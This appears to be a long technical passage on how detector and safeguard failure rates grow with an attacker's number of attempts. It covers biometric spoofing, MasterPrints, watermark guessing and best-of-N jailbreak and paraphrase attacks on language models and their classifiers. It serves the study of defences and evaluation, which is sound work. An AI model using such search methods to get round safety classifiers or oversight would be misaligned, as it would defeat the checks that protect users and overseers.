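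False acceptance was highest when the attacker had both the right software and the right recordings. It fell when either was wrong, and was lowest when both were wrong and the attacker had few recordings of the target. This fits the earlier formula for a substitute detector, in which a search improves only the part of the score that the two detectors share. Since a real attacker would probably lack the right software and recordings, the 12% to 28% is better read as a worst case for searching a thousand voices by average score.

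Kinnunen, Vestman and two other researchers had already tried a more realistic attack, in which attackers looked for victims who sounded like them. Each attacker used one voice-comparison system to find the most similar speakers among more than 7,000 people in VoxCeleb, then tried to pass as them on a different system. Nobody came close to being accepted. Sholokhov and colleagues suggest that the attackers' search system may have been too weak. The two systems did tend to rank targets in a similar order, which suggests that an attack might succeed with a larger collection of voices.

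The curves describe an old generation of voice software, since the i-vector method dates from 2011 and the x-vector from 2018. This x-vector system had an equal error rate of 3.6% on the standard VoxCeleb test, and later neural networks have brought the rate below 1%. The curves for a more accurate system should lie further to the right, but we cannot use the equal error rate to work out how far, because that rate depends little on the upper tail of the impostors' scores.

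### One input that matches many people

The voice attacker starts a new search for every target. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, considered an attacker who knows nothing about the target and looks for a single input that the system will accept as many different people. They extended the term "wolf" from people who resemble many others to any such input, including an artificial one. Their measure is the success rate of the best possible wolf:

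$$\mathrm{WAP} = \max_{s}\ \operatorname*{Ave}_{t}\ \Pr[\text{the system accepts } s \text{ as person } t].$$

The ordinary false acceptance rate averages over human inputs $s$ as well as over enrolled people $t$. The wolf attack probability takes the maximum over inputs instead, so it is never below the false acceptance rate. For an attacker who reuses one item on everyone, the degradation curve starts at the false acceptance rate when N = 1 and cannot rise above the wolf attack probability, however long the search. Une and colleagues also show that an attacker needs at least 1/WAP inputs to cover every enrolled person, since each input covers at most a share WAP of them.

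Une and colleagues calculated the measure for a simple fingerprint matcher. It compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, and accepts a print if enough of them match the enrolled print in position and direction. In their example there are 400 possible positions and four directions, the enrolled print has 40 minutiae, and 25 have to match. Earlier researchers had estimated that a forger who submits 40 random minutiae would succeed with probability of about $2^{-80}$. Une and colleagues corrected this to about $2^{-111}$, but found that a print with a minutia at all 400 positions would succeed with probability $2^{-21}$, or about one in two million.

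The crowded print works because every enrolled minutia agrees in position, and a random direction is right a quarter of the time. On average, ten of the 40 minutiae agree in both position and direction. If the matcher required only ten, this print would match more than half of all people. The earlier researchers said that a system could easily spot and reject such a print. Une and colleagues reply that one should first measure the matching method without other safeguards.

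Their other, more extreme example is a finger-vein matcher that labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image of only ambiguous pixels produces no mismatches, so the matcher accepts it as everyone at any threshold. The false acceptance rate does not reflect this, because no human finger produces such an image. The flaw is in the matching step, and Une and colleagues had not found an image that would get through the whole system, including vein extraction.

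### MasterPrints

Phones made the search for such inputs more practical. Their fingerprint sensors are often too small to capture a whole fingertip, so a phone stores several partial prints when the owner enrols and later accepts a finger that matches any of them. In a data set with twelve partial prints per person, each attempt is compared with all twelve. If a random partial print from someone else has an independent 0.1% chance of matching each one, its chance of unlocking the phone is about 1.2%.

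*MasterPrint* (Roy, Memon and Ross, 2017) looked for partial fingerprints that match unusually many people. Some were selected from real fingerprints, and others were built by repeatedly altering a pattern of minutiae and keeping the changes that matched more people. At a false match rate of 0.1%, one MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the stored partial prints but 10.6% of the people, according to a passage from the paper in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017). Twelve independent chances per person at 1.4% each would match about 16% of people, so a person's partial prints must resemble one another somewhat. Roy told Washington Square News (*Tandon Professor Discovers Faults in iPhone Fingerprint Sensor*, 2017) that synthetic MasterPrints could match 26% to 65% of users within five attempts, depending on how many partial prints were stored for each user.

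Those synthetic MasterPrints were lists of minutiae, which an attacker would still have to turn into an image. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) searched for whole images instead. They trained a neural network to turn 100 input numbers into a realistic partial fingerprint, then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best inputs. In each round, the algorithm generated a batch of fingerprints, counted how many people each one matched, and chose new inputs close to those that had matched the most people. Each search lasted three days.

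Before any search, the network's random output had about twice the false match rate of real prints, which made it a better source of candidates for an attacker. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the network produces common features more often than real fingers do.

The experiment used twelve partial prints from each of 720 people, with half of the people used for the search and the other half for the test. The table shows the share of people matched at three false match rates per comparison. VeriFinger, Innovatrics and Bozorth3 are fingerprint-matching programs, and the search used VeriFinger. The first row is a calculation that assumes twelve independent comparisons.

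| Attack | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random print | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| One MasterPrint, VeriFinger | 1.9% | 6.6% | 33% |
| Five MasterPrints in turn, VeriFinger | 6.9% | 31% | 78% |
| One DeepMasterPrint, VeriFinger | 1.1% | 22.5% | 77% |
| The same, on the people used in the search | 6.9% | 29% | 89% |
| One DeepMasterPrint, Innovatrics | 0.8% | 3.6% | 25% |
| One DeepMasterPrint, Bozorth3 | 0% | 2.8% | 31% |

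(For one MasterPrint at 0.1%, the 6.6% that Bontrager and colleagues obtained from Roy is lower than the 10.6% in the original paper. They do not explain the difference.)

At a false match rate of 0.1%, one DeepMasterPrint unlocked about 19 times as many accounts as a random print would, fairly close to the number unlocked by the set of five MasterPrints. The search was far less successful at 0.01%. Its print matched 25 of the 360 people it was optimised on but only four of the 360 in the test (1.1%), so most of its success was specific to the first group. The 1.1% is a rough figure because it is based on only four matches.

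Bontrager and colleagues considered a false match rate of 0.01% an unlikely setting because it would inconvenience genuine users. NIST's current limit is also 0.01%, but it applies to each person rather than each comparison of two prints. A phone that compares each finger with twelve stored prints at 0.01% per comparison would admit up to 0.12% of strangers, about twelve times NIST's limit.

For Innovatrics and Bozorth3, the researchers used a print optimised at the strictest setting, since such prints transferred best. They describe this print as about 30 times as effective as an average fingerprint on Bozorth3. That figure compares the share of people matched, each with twelve stored prints, to the false match rate for a single print. A random print also gets twelve chances per person, and if these are independent, the optimised print is only two to three times as effective.

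These results cover one search length and three thresholds, so they don't show how success grew during the three days. As with private screening of voices, the attacker searches beforehand, so a retry limit restricts only the tries on the victim's phone. An attacker limited to five tries does better with five prints that match different people than with the five best individual prints. At the 0.1% threshold, the five MasterPrints matched 31% of people, close to the 33% they would match if each were as good as the single MasterPrint and no two matched the same person. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) extends the evolutionary search to sets of prints, to maximize the chance of a match within a fixed number of attempts.

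All the matches took place in software, and nobody in these studies unlocked a phone with a fake finger. Phone makers' own matchers may behave differently from the programs tested. Andy Adler, a biometrics researcher at Carleton University, thought the danger "almost certainly not as worrisome as presented," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Researchers find smartphone fingerprint sensors potentially vulnerable to masterprints*. But he also pointed out that getting into one phone in ten would be good odds for a thief.

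### A hundred images from one prompt

Hashmi and colleagues ran the shorter search described earlier against a detector that certifies an image only if known generators cannot closely reproduce it. After optimisation, the best of the attacker's 100 images scored 0.0154, below both of the detector's thresholds. The lower threshold, 0.0365, is meant for ordinary users and lets through 1% of unaltered generated images. The higher threshold, 0.038, lets through 1% of generated images whose pixels an attacker has optimised.

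If the hundred candidates had been independent draws from the images used to set the lower threshold, there would have been a 63% chance of at least one passing. A failure would therefore not have been very surprising, but the best candidate reached only 41% of the threshold before optimisation. This is probably because all hundred came from one prompt and so showed much the same scene. Hashmi and colleagues observe that visually complex images are generally harder for a generator to reproduce, which raises their scores. An attacker might therefore gain more from a hundred different prompts, particularly for crowded scenes, than from a hundred versions of the same picture.

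Another of their tests suggests higher scores are possible. They applied 24 common alterations, such as cropping, compression and added text, to generated images. Heavy random noise raised the score to 0.0366, just above the lower threshold, but it damaged the image far more than the attacker's limit of 8/255 allows. Scores for the other 23 stayed below both thresholds.

Hashmi and colleagues do not claim that the detector withstands longer searches or other optimisation methods, and they accept that an attacker with unlimited computing power could eventually find an image that crosses any fixed threshold. The detector may be harder to fool than the test suggests, because the test used only one generator's threshold, whereas a full certificate requires the image to pass for every generator on the detector's list.

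The 1% limits apply to each image an attacker submits, not to a whole attack of a hundred images. Limiting such an attack to a 1% chance of success would require a false-certificate rate of about 1 in 10,000 per image. The defender can generate as many test images as needed, but each takes 11.67 seconds to score. Showing that the detector meets this rate would take about 30,000 images with no false certificates, or four days on one graphics processor for each generator.

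### What a stricter threshold costs the attacker

A threshold can also be expressed as the number of candidates an attacker should expect to need. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for secret keys. Its method is for a company that rents out robot-control software and wants to prove that somebody else's robot is running it. The software starts each short sequence of movements from random numbers, and the company mixes in numbers generated from its key. To check a suspect robot, the company records its movements, estimates the starting numbers, and scores how well they agree with the key. It adds up the scores from 16 runs and accepts the key if the total reaches a threshold.

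Here the attacker does not have the key and tries random keys until the check accepts one. The chance of success follows the same formula as for the best of N independent candidates. If a wrong key passes with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ guesses on average.

| Threshold | Chance that a wrong key passes | Expected guesses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Measured |
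| 18.3 | 1 in a million | 1 million | Fitted bell curve |
| 23.1 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | Fitted bell curve |

An attacker who is expected to need 1,000 guesses may succeed sooner. The chance of success reaches one half after about 690 guesses and 63% after 1,000. There are more than $10^{38}$ possible 128-bit keys, but at the lowest threshold so many wrong keys pass that the length gives no further protection.

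The true key's total averaged 38.6 with a standard deviation of 3.5, while wrong keys scored around zero. This is a separation of about ten, compared with three for the detector in the worked example, and the true key should practically always pass even at a threshold of 23.1. If the fitted curve is right, the owner could therefore raise the threshold enough to multiply the attacker's expected budget by a thousand and lose hardly any genuine acceptances.

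The lower two rows of the table depend on that condition. Liu and colleagues tested 1,024 wrong keys on recordings of one robot-control model performing one set of tasks. Resampling the runs into 200,000 groups of 16 added no new keys, so the data give little information about events much rarer than one in a thousand. A bell curve and another standard distribution both matched the measured rate at 11.8, where there were data to fit, but they could still disagree widely at one in a billion. Liu and colleagues therefore present the lower rates as results of the statistical model and say that none of this is a cryptographic proof.

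The calculation also assumes that an attacker learns nothing from earlier guesses. Liu and colleagues pass each key through a hash function, so neighbouring keys produce unrelated numbers. When they tried to improve a wrong key step by step, a high score did not help them choose the next key. They found one key that did well on a single run, but its total over the group was −1.3, compared with 39.0 for the true key.

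Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, attacked Amazon's Rekognition service, which returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 for whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker submits up to 100 prepared faces, uses the scores to estimate what the software has stored about the target, and generates a matching face. When a match required a score of 80 (the default) or 90, the attack's success rate approached 100% with 60 queries. At 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the success rate stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose steeply to 92.8% at 100.

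If a stricter threshold lets through a thousandth as many candidates, blind guessing takes a thousand times as long. But raising the threshold from 90 to 99 delayed this guided search by only some tens of queries. When Kim and colleagues reran an earlier attack with 100 queries, it succeeded 21% of the time at a threshold of 80, 9% at 90 and 0.3% at 99.

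## Estimating the curve when some targets are easier than others

Most of the measured curves above average over many targets, such as customers' accounts or passages of machine-written text, and some targets are much easier to break than others. So a detector's false acceptance rate for one random candidate doesn't determine the rest of its curve.

Let $p$ be the chance that one random candidate succeeds against a given target, and suppose three populations of targets each have an average $p$ of 1%. In population A, every target has $p$ = 1%. In population B, half the targets have $p$ = 2% and the other half have $p$ = 0. In population C, $p$ varies more smoothly, with about two thirds of targets below 1% and a few above 5%.

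| N | A: all targets at 1% | B: half at 2%, half at 0 | C: smooth spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 78% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 93% |

In population B, half the targets can't be broken however long the attacker searches, so the curve levels off at 50%. The curves for B and C are almost the same up to N = 100, and a tester who stopped there could easily miss that B's detector permanently protects half its users while C's eventually protects almost nobody.

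If $f(p)$ is the distribution of $p$ over targets, and tries at the same target are independent, the height of the curve is

$$\mathrm{FAR}_N = 1 - \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\, dp.$$

For a given average $p$, any variation between targets lowers the curve beyond N = 1, so the formula for identical targets is an upper bound, as Bay and Yearick showed. An owner who uses it will not underestimate how often a blind search succeeds, but may reject many genuine users to stop attacks that would have failed anyway.

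### How averaging produces a power law

A single target's chance of surviving N candidates is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially, so each further hundred candidates multiplies it by the same factor. The average over targets falls more slowly because the easy targets tend to fail first, and the remaining ones are harder. In population C, the average $p$ is 1% at the start but only about 0.05% among the targets that survive 1,000 candidates.

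Population C follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. A small $a$ puts many targets close to zero. (In population C, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 49.5.) To find the distribution of $p$ among the survivors of N candidates, we multiply the density by $(1-p)^N$. That only changes $b$ to $b+N$, so the survivors also follow a Beta distribution, with mean $a/(a+b+N)$. The next candidate breaks that share of them. If $S_N$ is the share of targets still unbroken,

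$$\frac{S_{N+1}}{S_N} = 1 - \frac{a}{a+b+N}.$$

Once N is much larger than $b$, each further candidate removes a fraction of about $a/N$ of the survivors, and a quantity that shrinks in this way falls as N to the power $-a$. Multiplying all the steps together gives the exact result and its limit,

$$S_N = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

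where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In population C, a search ten times as long eventually divides the number of survivors by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues used this kind of averaging in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) to explain a puzzle in repeated attempts with language models. Earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. (When success is close to 100%, it almost equals the share of targets still unbroken.) Yet on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 test prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found the exponential fall that independent attempts should produce.

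The average survival rate follows a power law in $N$ with exponent $a$ if the density of targets near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{a-1}$, and under mild conditions the converse also holds. The targets that survive a long search mostly have $p$ below about $1/N$, so the curve depends on how many targets lie that close to zero. If $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 2%, its average would still be 1%, but the exponent would be 1 and only 5% of targets would survive 1,000 candidates, compared with 22% in population C.

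In the earlier data, the failure rate for one language model, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attempts on this model succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so it had no concentration of prompts with a near-zero chance of success per attempt to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

Differences between targets could also explain why, in the test by Sadasivan and colleagues, one paraphrase got past OpenAI's classifier 7.5% of the time but the best of ten did so only 20.8% of the time. These two figures aren't enough to determine how the targets differ. A Beta distribution with $a$ of about 0.08 and $b$ of about 1 reproduces both, and predicts 34% success for the best of a hundred. A population in which 21% of passages have a 36% chance per paraphrase and the rest have none also reproduces both, but predicts only 21% success for the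 best of a hundred.

### Whether the power law is real

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the curve is not a clean power law, because the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a bell curve across targets. This leaves fewer targets with $p$ very close to zero than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising slowly as the search gets longer.

Biroli tested this on up to 400 prompts with 10,000 attempts at each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without levelling off. A rise at small N is weak evidence, because a Beta distribution produces one too. For population C, the exponent is about 0.33 at N = 100 and approaches 0.5 later. The forecasts are better evidence. Biroli fitted the formula to separate results, with 300 answers to each of 100 variants of every prompt, and used it to forecast the surviving share after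 10,000 variants with one answer each. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two language models, while those from a Beta fit to the same 100 variants were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. On one of the two models, the fits were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

At around 1,000 attempts the measured curve dropped away, and its exponent shot up towards 100. Other researchers had interpreted a similar drop as a change from a power law to an exponential one. Biroli attributes it to the size of the dataset. An average over P targets is a sum of P exponentials, and after a long enough search only the hardest target still contributes, so that

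$$S_N \approx \frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{P}.$$

If the hardest of 400 targets has a success probability of $p$ = 1% per attempt, going from 1,000 to 1,100 attempts divides the surviving share by 2.7. A power law with exponent 2 would divide it by 1.2. Biroli checked the explanation by redrawing the curve for random subsets of the prompts, and the drop moved to longer searches as the subsets grew. Once the surviving share falls below one in 400, the curve describes the last prompt and is little guide to language models in general.

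The main results come from a single dataset, and an automated judge decided which attempts had succeeded. In an audit of one model, people agreed with only 14% of the attempts that judge marked as successes. When Biroli used a stricter judge, which people agreed with 79% of the time, the formula's forecasts held up but the fitted values changed. The case against a fixed exponent is therefore fairly strong for these data, but the number of targets near zero depends heavily on what counts as a success.

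### Estimating the curve from stored attempts

Suppose a tester makes M independent attempts at one target and k of them succeed. The obvious way to estimate the chance of success within N attempts is to put $k/M$ into the usual formula, giving $1-(1-k/M)^N$. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a different one:

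$$1 - \frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

The estimate is one minus the share of possible sets of N stored attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts, two successes and N = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The plug-in formula gives 1 − (1 − 2/10)^5, or 67%. Any set of five chosen without regard to the results is a fair sample of five attempts, so averaging over all the sets introduces no bias. The plug-in formula in effect draws the five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

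Chen and colleagues developed the estimator to evaluate programs written by a language model, where success in N attempts means that at least one of the N programs passes its tests. Binomial coefficients for hundreds of attempts are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues use the equivalent form $1 - \prod_{i=M-k+1}^{M}(1 - N/i)$ and multiply the terms one at a time. For the example, this gives 1 − (4/9)(5/10).

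The bias of the plug-in formula can be large. Suppose a tester tries 100 candidates on each target in population A. At N = 100, the plug-in estimates average 47%, while the true rate is 63%. At N = 1,000, they average only 63%, while the true rate is over 99.9%. About 37% of the targets have no successes in the test, so the formula gives them a success rate of zero at every N.

The same counting works for AUC. If a genuine item outscores $m$ of the $M$ stored candidates, it outscores every member of a random set of $N$ candidates with probability $\binom{m}{N}/\binom{M}{N}$. Averaging this probability over genuine items gives AUC at $N$. For the bank's ten invented scores and $N = 2$, AUC is 0.66. The earlier figure of 0.688 was higher because the attacker could pick the same stranger twice.

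Both estimators require that N be no larger than M and that the attempts be interchangeable. If each attempt builds on the last, as in a guided search, a random set of stored attempts does not resemble a real attack, so the tester has to repeat the whole search.

### Stopping at the first success

Testers often save money by moving on to the next target as soon as one attempt succeeds. If the first success comes on attempt $T$, estimating $p$ as $1/T$ gives a result that is too high on average. For a target with a true $p$ of 1%, these estimates average 4.65%. About one such target in a hundred is broken on the first attempt and gets an estimate of 100%, about one in a hundred is broken on the second and gets 50%, and no estimate can go below zero to offset these. If the tester had fixed the number of attempts $M$ in advance and counted $k$ successes, the estimate $k/M$ would have been unbiased.

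Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied an equivalent of the plug-in formula to records of this kind. Such records do support a simpler estimate of the curve at N, the share of targets that fell within N attempts. This estimate is unbiased if the tester would have made at least N attempts at every target, but it is noisier than the estimator of Chen and colleagues because each target contributes only a yes or a no.

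A tester who also wants to estimate each target's $p$ can continue to the second success and use $1/(T-1)$, where $T$ is the total number of attempts made. This estimate is unbiased. Another solution is to fit the distribution of $p$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded results most probable. For each possible $p$, a target with $k$ successes in $n$ attempts contributes a factor of $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ to the likelihood, whether the tester fixed $n$ beforehand or stopped at a success.

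### How uncertain the curve is

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts at each of 100 targets from population B. Treating these attempts as a million independent ones gives a standard error of 0.01 percentage points for the average $p$. The real standard error is about 0.1 points, because another sample of 100 targets would contain a different number of hard ones. At N = 1,000 the curve's standard error is 5 points, and further attempts at the same targets would hardly reduce it.

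The usual remedy is to resample the targets. The tester draws 100 targets at random, with replacement, from the 100 tested, keeps each target's attempts together, and recalculates the whole curve. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each N form a confidence interval. In the example, it would run from about 40% to 60% at N = 1,000. Biroli calculated the uncertainty of the fitted values this way, with 200 resamples of the prompts.

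Resampling targets is not enough if every target faces the same candidates, as when a tester tries the same hundred strangers on every customer. One stranger whose voice resembles many customers' voices could raise the result for many accounts, so the tester has to resample the strangers as well. Resampling also fails when no target has been broken, because every resample gives zero. Breaking none of 100 independent targets is compatible with up to about 3% of all targets being breakable at that budget.

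Neighbouring points on the curve tend to err in the same direction because the tester calculates them from the same attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, prove that for a single target, the estimate at one N determines the estimate at every other N unless all or none of the attempts succeeded. In the example of ten attempts, an estimate of 78% at N = 5 means that two attempts succeeded, so the estimates must be 20% at N = 1 and 53% at N = 3. A smooth curve is therefore no sign of precision. Fifty points close to a fitted line may contain little more information than a few independent ones.

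The points on the curve also differ in precision. With 100 attempts at one target whose $p$ is 1%, the standard error is 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 percentage points at N = 100. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes independent points with equal errors, so it gives too much weight to some parts of the curve and understates the uncertainty. To compare two detectors on the same targets, the tester should repeatedly resample the targets, use the same sample for both detectors, and calculate the difference between the curves each time. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap doesn't account for the possibility that a hard target is hard for both detectors.

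### Extending the curve to longer searches

Estimating success rates at budgets larger than M requires a model of the curve beyond M. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the measured points on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues tested this on sets of 100 to 200 problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem, and found that it often predicted success rates above 100%. Even if the curve eventually follows a power law, the points at small N may come from a range where other terms still dominate.

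They estimated the curve more accurately by fitting a Beta distribution to the numbers of successes and failures for each problem, then calculating the curve from the fit. They also spent more attempts on problems with few successes, because easy problems add little information about a long search, which will succeed on them anyway. Kazdan and colleagues derive a formula for a related estimator, which implies that the most useful problems for predicting success at N are those with $p$ near $1/(2N)$.

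Feng and colleagues use the same kind of fit but start from the surviving share measured at $n$ attempts and extend it with the fitted exponent:

$$S_N \approx S_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

They predicted success rates at N = 1,000 for twelve combinations of attack, language model and judge, using 100 attempts at each of 159 prompts. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in formula. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, their prediction was 89.4% and the plug-in formula gave 77.2%. These predictions extrapolated tenfold. Biroli found the Beta fit noticeably less accurate when extrapolating a hundredfold, so its accuracy at 1,000 attempts doesn't justify trusting it at a million.

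### Extreme value theory

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates over the number of queries instead of the number of attempts on each target. It predicts how dangerous the worst query will be when a language model receives many more queries than its developers tested. Each query has its own probability of producing a prohibited answer. That probability corresponds to a candidate's score, so the worst query is the attacker's best of N candidates.

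The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Its central theorem, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) restates, concerns the highest of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. Normal scores lead to the Gumbel family, heavy power-law tails to the Fréchet family, and many scores with an upper limit to the Weibull family. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses a related result, that the part of a distribution above a high threshold approximately follows one standard form, the generalized Pareto distribution. With either result, only the few highest observations help with the forecast, however large the full sample.

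Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They convert each query's probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$ and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score,

$$\ln \Pr[\text{score} > \psi] \approx c\,\psi + d,$$

and extend the line until the share is one in $n$. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

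The detector from the worked example shows how the assumption can fail. With normal attack scores, one candidate in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through those two points predicts that one in 100,000 exceeds 4.62, a little above the true value of 4.26. With the heavy-tailed scores used earlier, the line predicts 10.4, but the true value is 23.3. An owner who set a threshold from the line would be slightly too strict in the first case and far too lenient in the second. The voice model of Sholokhov and colleagues overshot for a similar reason.

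Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for an alternative method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

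The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the rival. Since 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. An owner who relies on a single forecast therefore has a good chance of getting a useful answer, but could get one that is wrong by a factor of thousands. Errors were much smaller, averaging 0.17 orders of magnitude, in a test on one model that used counts of actual answers to 10,000 queries.

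Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, say that for a forecast to be accurate, the line has to stay nearly straight as far as the forecast extends, and the sample has to include the kinds of query that will score highest later. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the other queries may give no sign that it exists. On real users' prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although it extended only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

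Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model. Such an attacker changes the distribution the candidates come from, so the ten highest scores from the old distribution may be of little use. The same problem affects the Beta fits, which assume that $p$ stays fixed for each target throughout the search.

### Targets with no successes

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,000 attempts at each of 313 prompts on five language models. Across the models, the share of prompts with at least one success ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%. On the most resistant model, 257 prompts had no successes.

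For any one of those prompts, chosen before the test, zero successes in 10,000 attempts would put the 95% upper limit on $p$ at about 0.03% and leave the lower limit at zero. If all 257 prompts had a $p$ of one in ten million, the test would have about a three in four chance of producing no successes, but an attacker who made ten million attempts at each prompt would break about 63% of them. If $p$ were exactly zero, the same attacker would break none. More failed attempts would reduce the upper limit, but they could never show whether a target is impossible to break or can be broken extremely rarely.

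Every way of handling targets with no observed successes involves an assumption. The plug-in formula sets their $p$ to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues require the fitted distribution to put the right share of targets in a bin just above zero, and Biroli records only that such targets survived a certain number of attempts. Both methods use the zeros correctly as data, but how $p$ varies below the smallest measurable value depends on the family of distributions the analyst chose. A Beta distribution has no targets at exactly zero, so its curve eventually rises to 100%. Adding a group of unbreakable targets to it would make the curve level off below 100%.

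Dropping the hardest targets is worse, because they determine the far end of the curve. Biroli fitted each prompt separately and averaged the fits, which left out prompts with fewer than three successes. The typical $p$ for one language model came out about twice as high as in the analysis that included every prompt.

A tester can sometimes measure a very small $p$ without making millions of attempts. Angell and colleagues draw from a modified source that produces successes more often, then weight each success by how likely the original source was to produce the same output. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method requires the probability of each output under both sources, so it works when the source is a language model but not when it is a crowd of strangers. If the modified source also produces no successes, $p$ remains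 unknown.

To establish that $p$ is zero, the tester needs evidence from outside the sample, such as a proof that no candidate's score can reach the threshold for that target. Without it, the tester can report how many targets had no successes and how many attempts each received, and draw the curve only up to the number of attempts made.

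## Curves that look robust because the attack is weak

A curve can also level off, or turn back in the defender's favour, because the attack behind it is poor. An attacker who may alter an image by up to 16/255 may also alter it by only 8/255, and one with 1,000 candidates may ignore 900 of them. Anything the attacker can submit on a small budget is therefore still available on a larger one. If $R(B)$ is the set of items within reach at budget $B$, the best score within reach is

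$$s^*(B) = \max_{x \in R(B)} s(x),$$

and it can't fall as $B$ grows. False acceptance at a fixed threshold is the share of targets for which $s^*(B)$ reaches the threshold, so it can only rise or stay level. AUC can only fall or stay level, because genuine items have to outscore $s^*(B)$.

Testers don't know $s^*(B)$. They run a particular attack, which finds an item within reach but usually not the best one. Apart from sampling error, the measured AUC is therefore an upper bound on the worst case. If it rises with the budget, the larger-budget attack missed something that the smaller-budget attack found. A flat stretch may mean that the attack got stuck or that it reached a real limit, such as targets that nobody can break. Even a steadily falling curve doesn't prove that the attack was strong.

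Separation is an exception to the rule because it also depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose genuine scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 1, and half the attack items score 0 while the other half score 10. Separation is about 4.2. If a larger budget lifts all the zeros to 10, separation rises to about 14 even though no attack item has got worse, because the attack scores no longer vary.

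A detector's miss rates at different attack budgets are comparable only if they are measured on the same targets. Many tests of detectors count only the altered images that fool a classifier, and a larger budget produces more of these. Suppose the attacker can fool the classifier on 10 images out of 100, and the detector misses 5 of those. With a larger budget, the attacker fools the classifier on 50, and the detector misses 10. The attacker now gets twice as many images past both the classifier and the detector, but the detector's miss rate has fallen from 50% to 20%.

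### Why a larger change can be easier to catch

A common cause of a rising curve is an attack that ignores the detector. Suppose a classifier labels images and a separate detector looks for signs of tampering. An attacker who wants a wrong label uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes the small pixel change that raises the classifier's error fastest, then trims the total change to the size limit. The error usually keeps rising after the label has changed, so the attack tends to use the whole limit. It leaves faint traces in the image at a limit of 2/255 and much stronger ones at 16/255. The attack doesn't penalize these traces, so altered images become easier to detect as the limit grows.

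Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured such a curve on driving scenes. Their detector scores each image by how closely the outputs of two programs match, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. When the attacker targeted only one of the programs, AUC rose as the limit on changes to the image grew from 1/255 to 16/255. They call this "the desired behavior", because a stronger change makes the two outputs differ more. That explanation fits this attacker, but it doesn't mean that the detector becomes safer as attackers gain more freedom.

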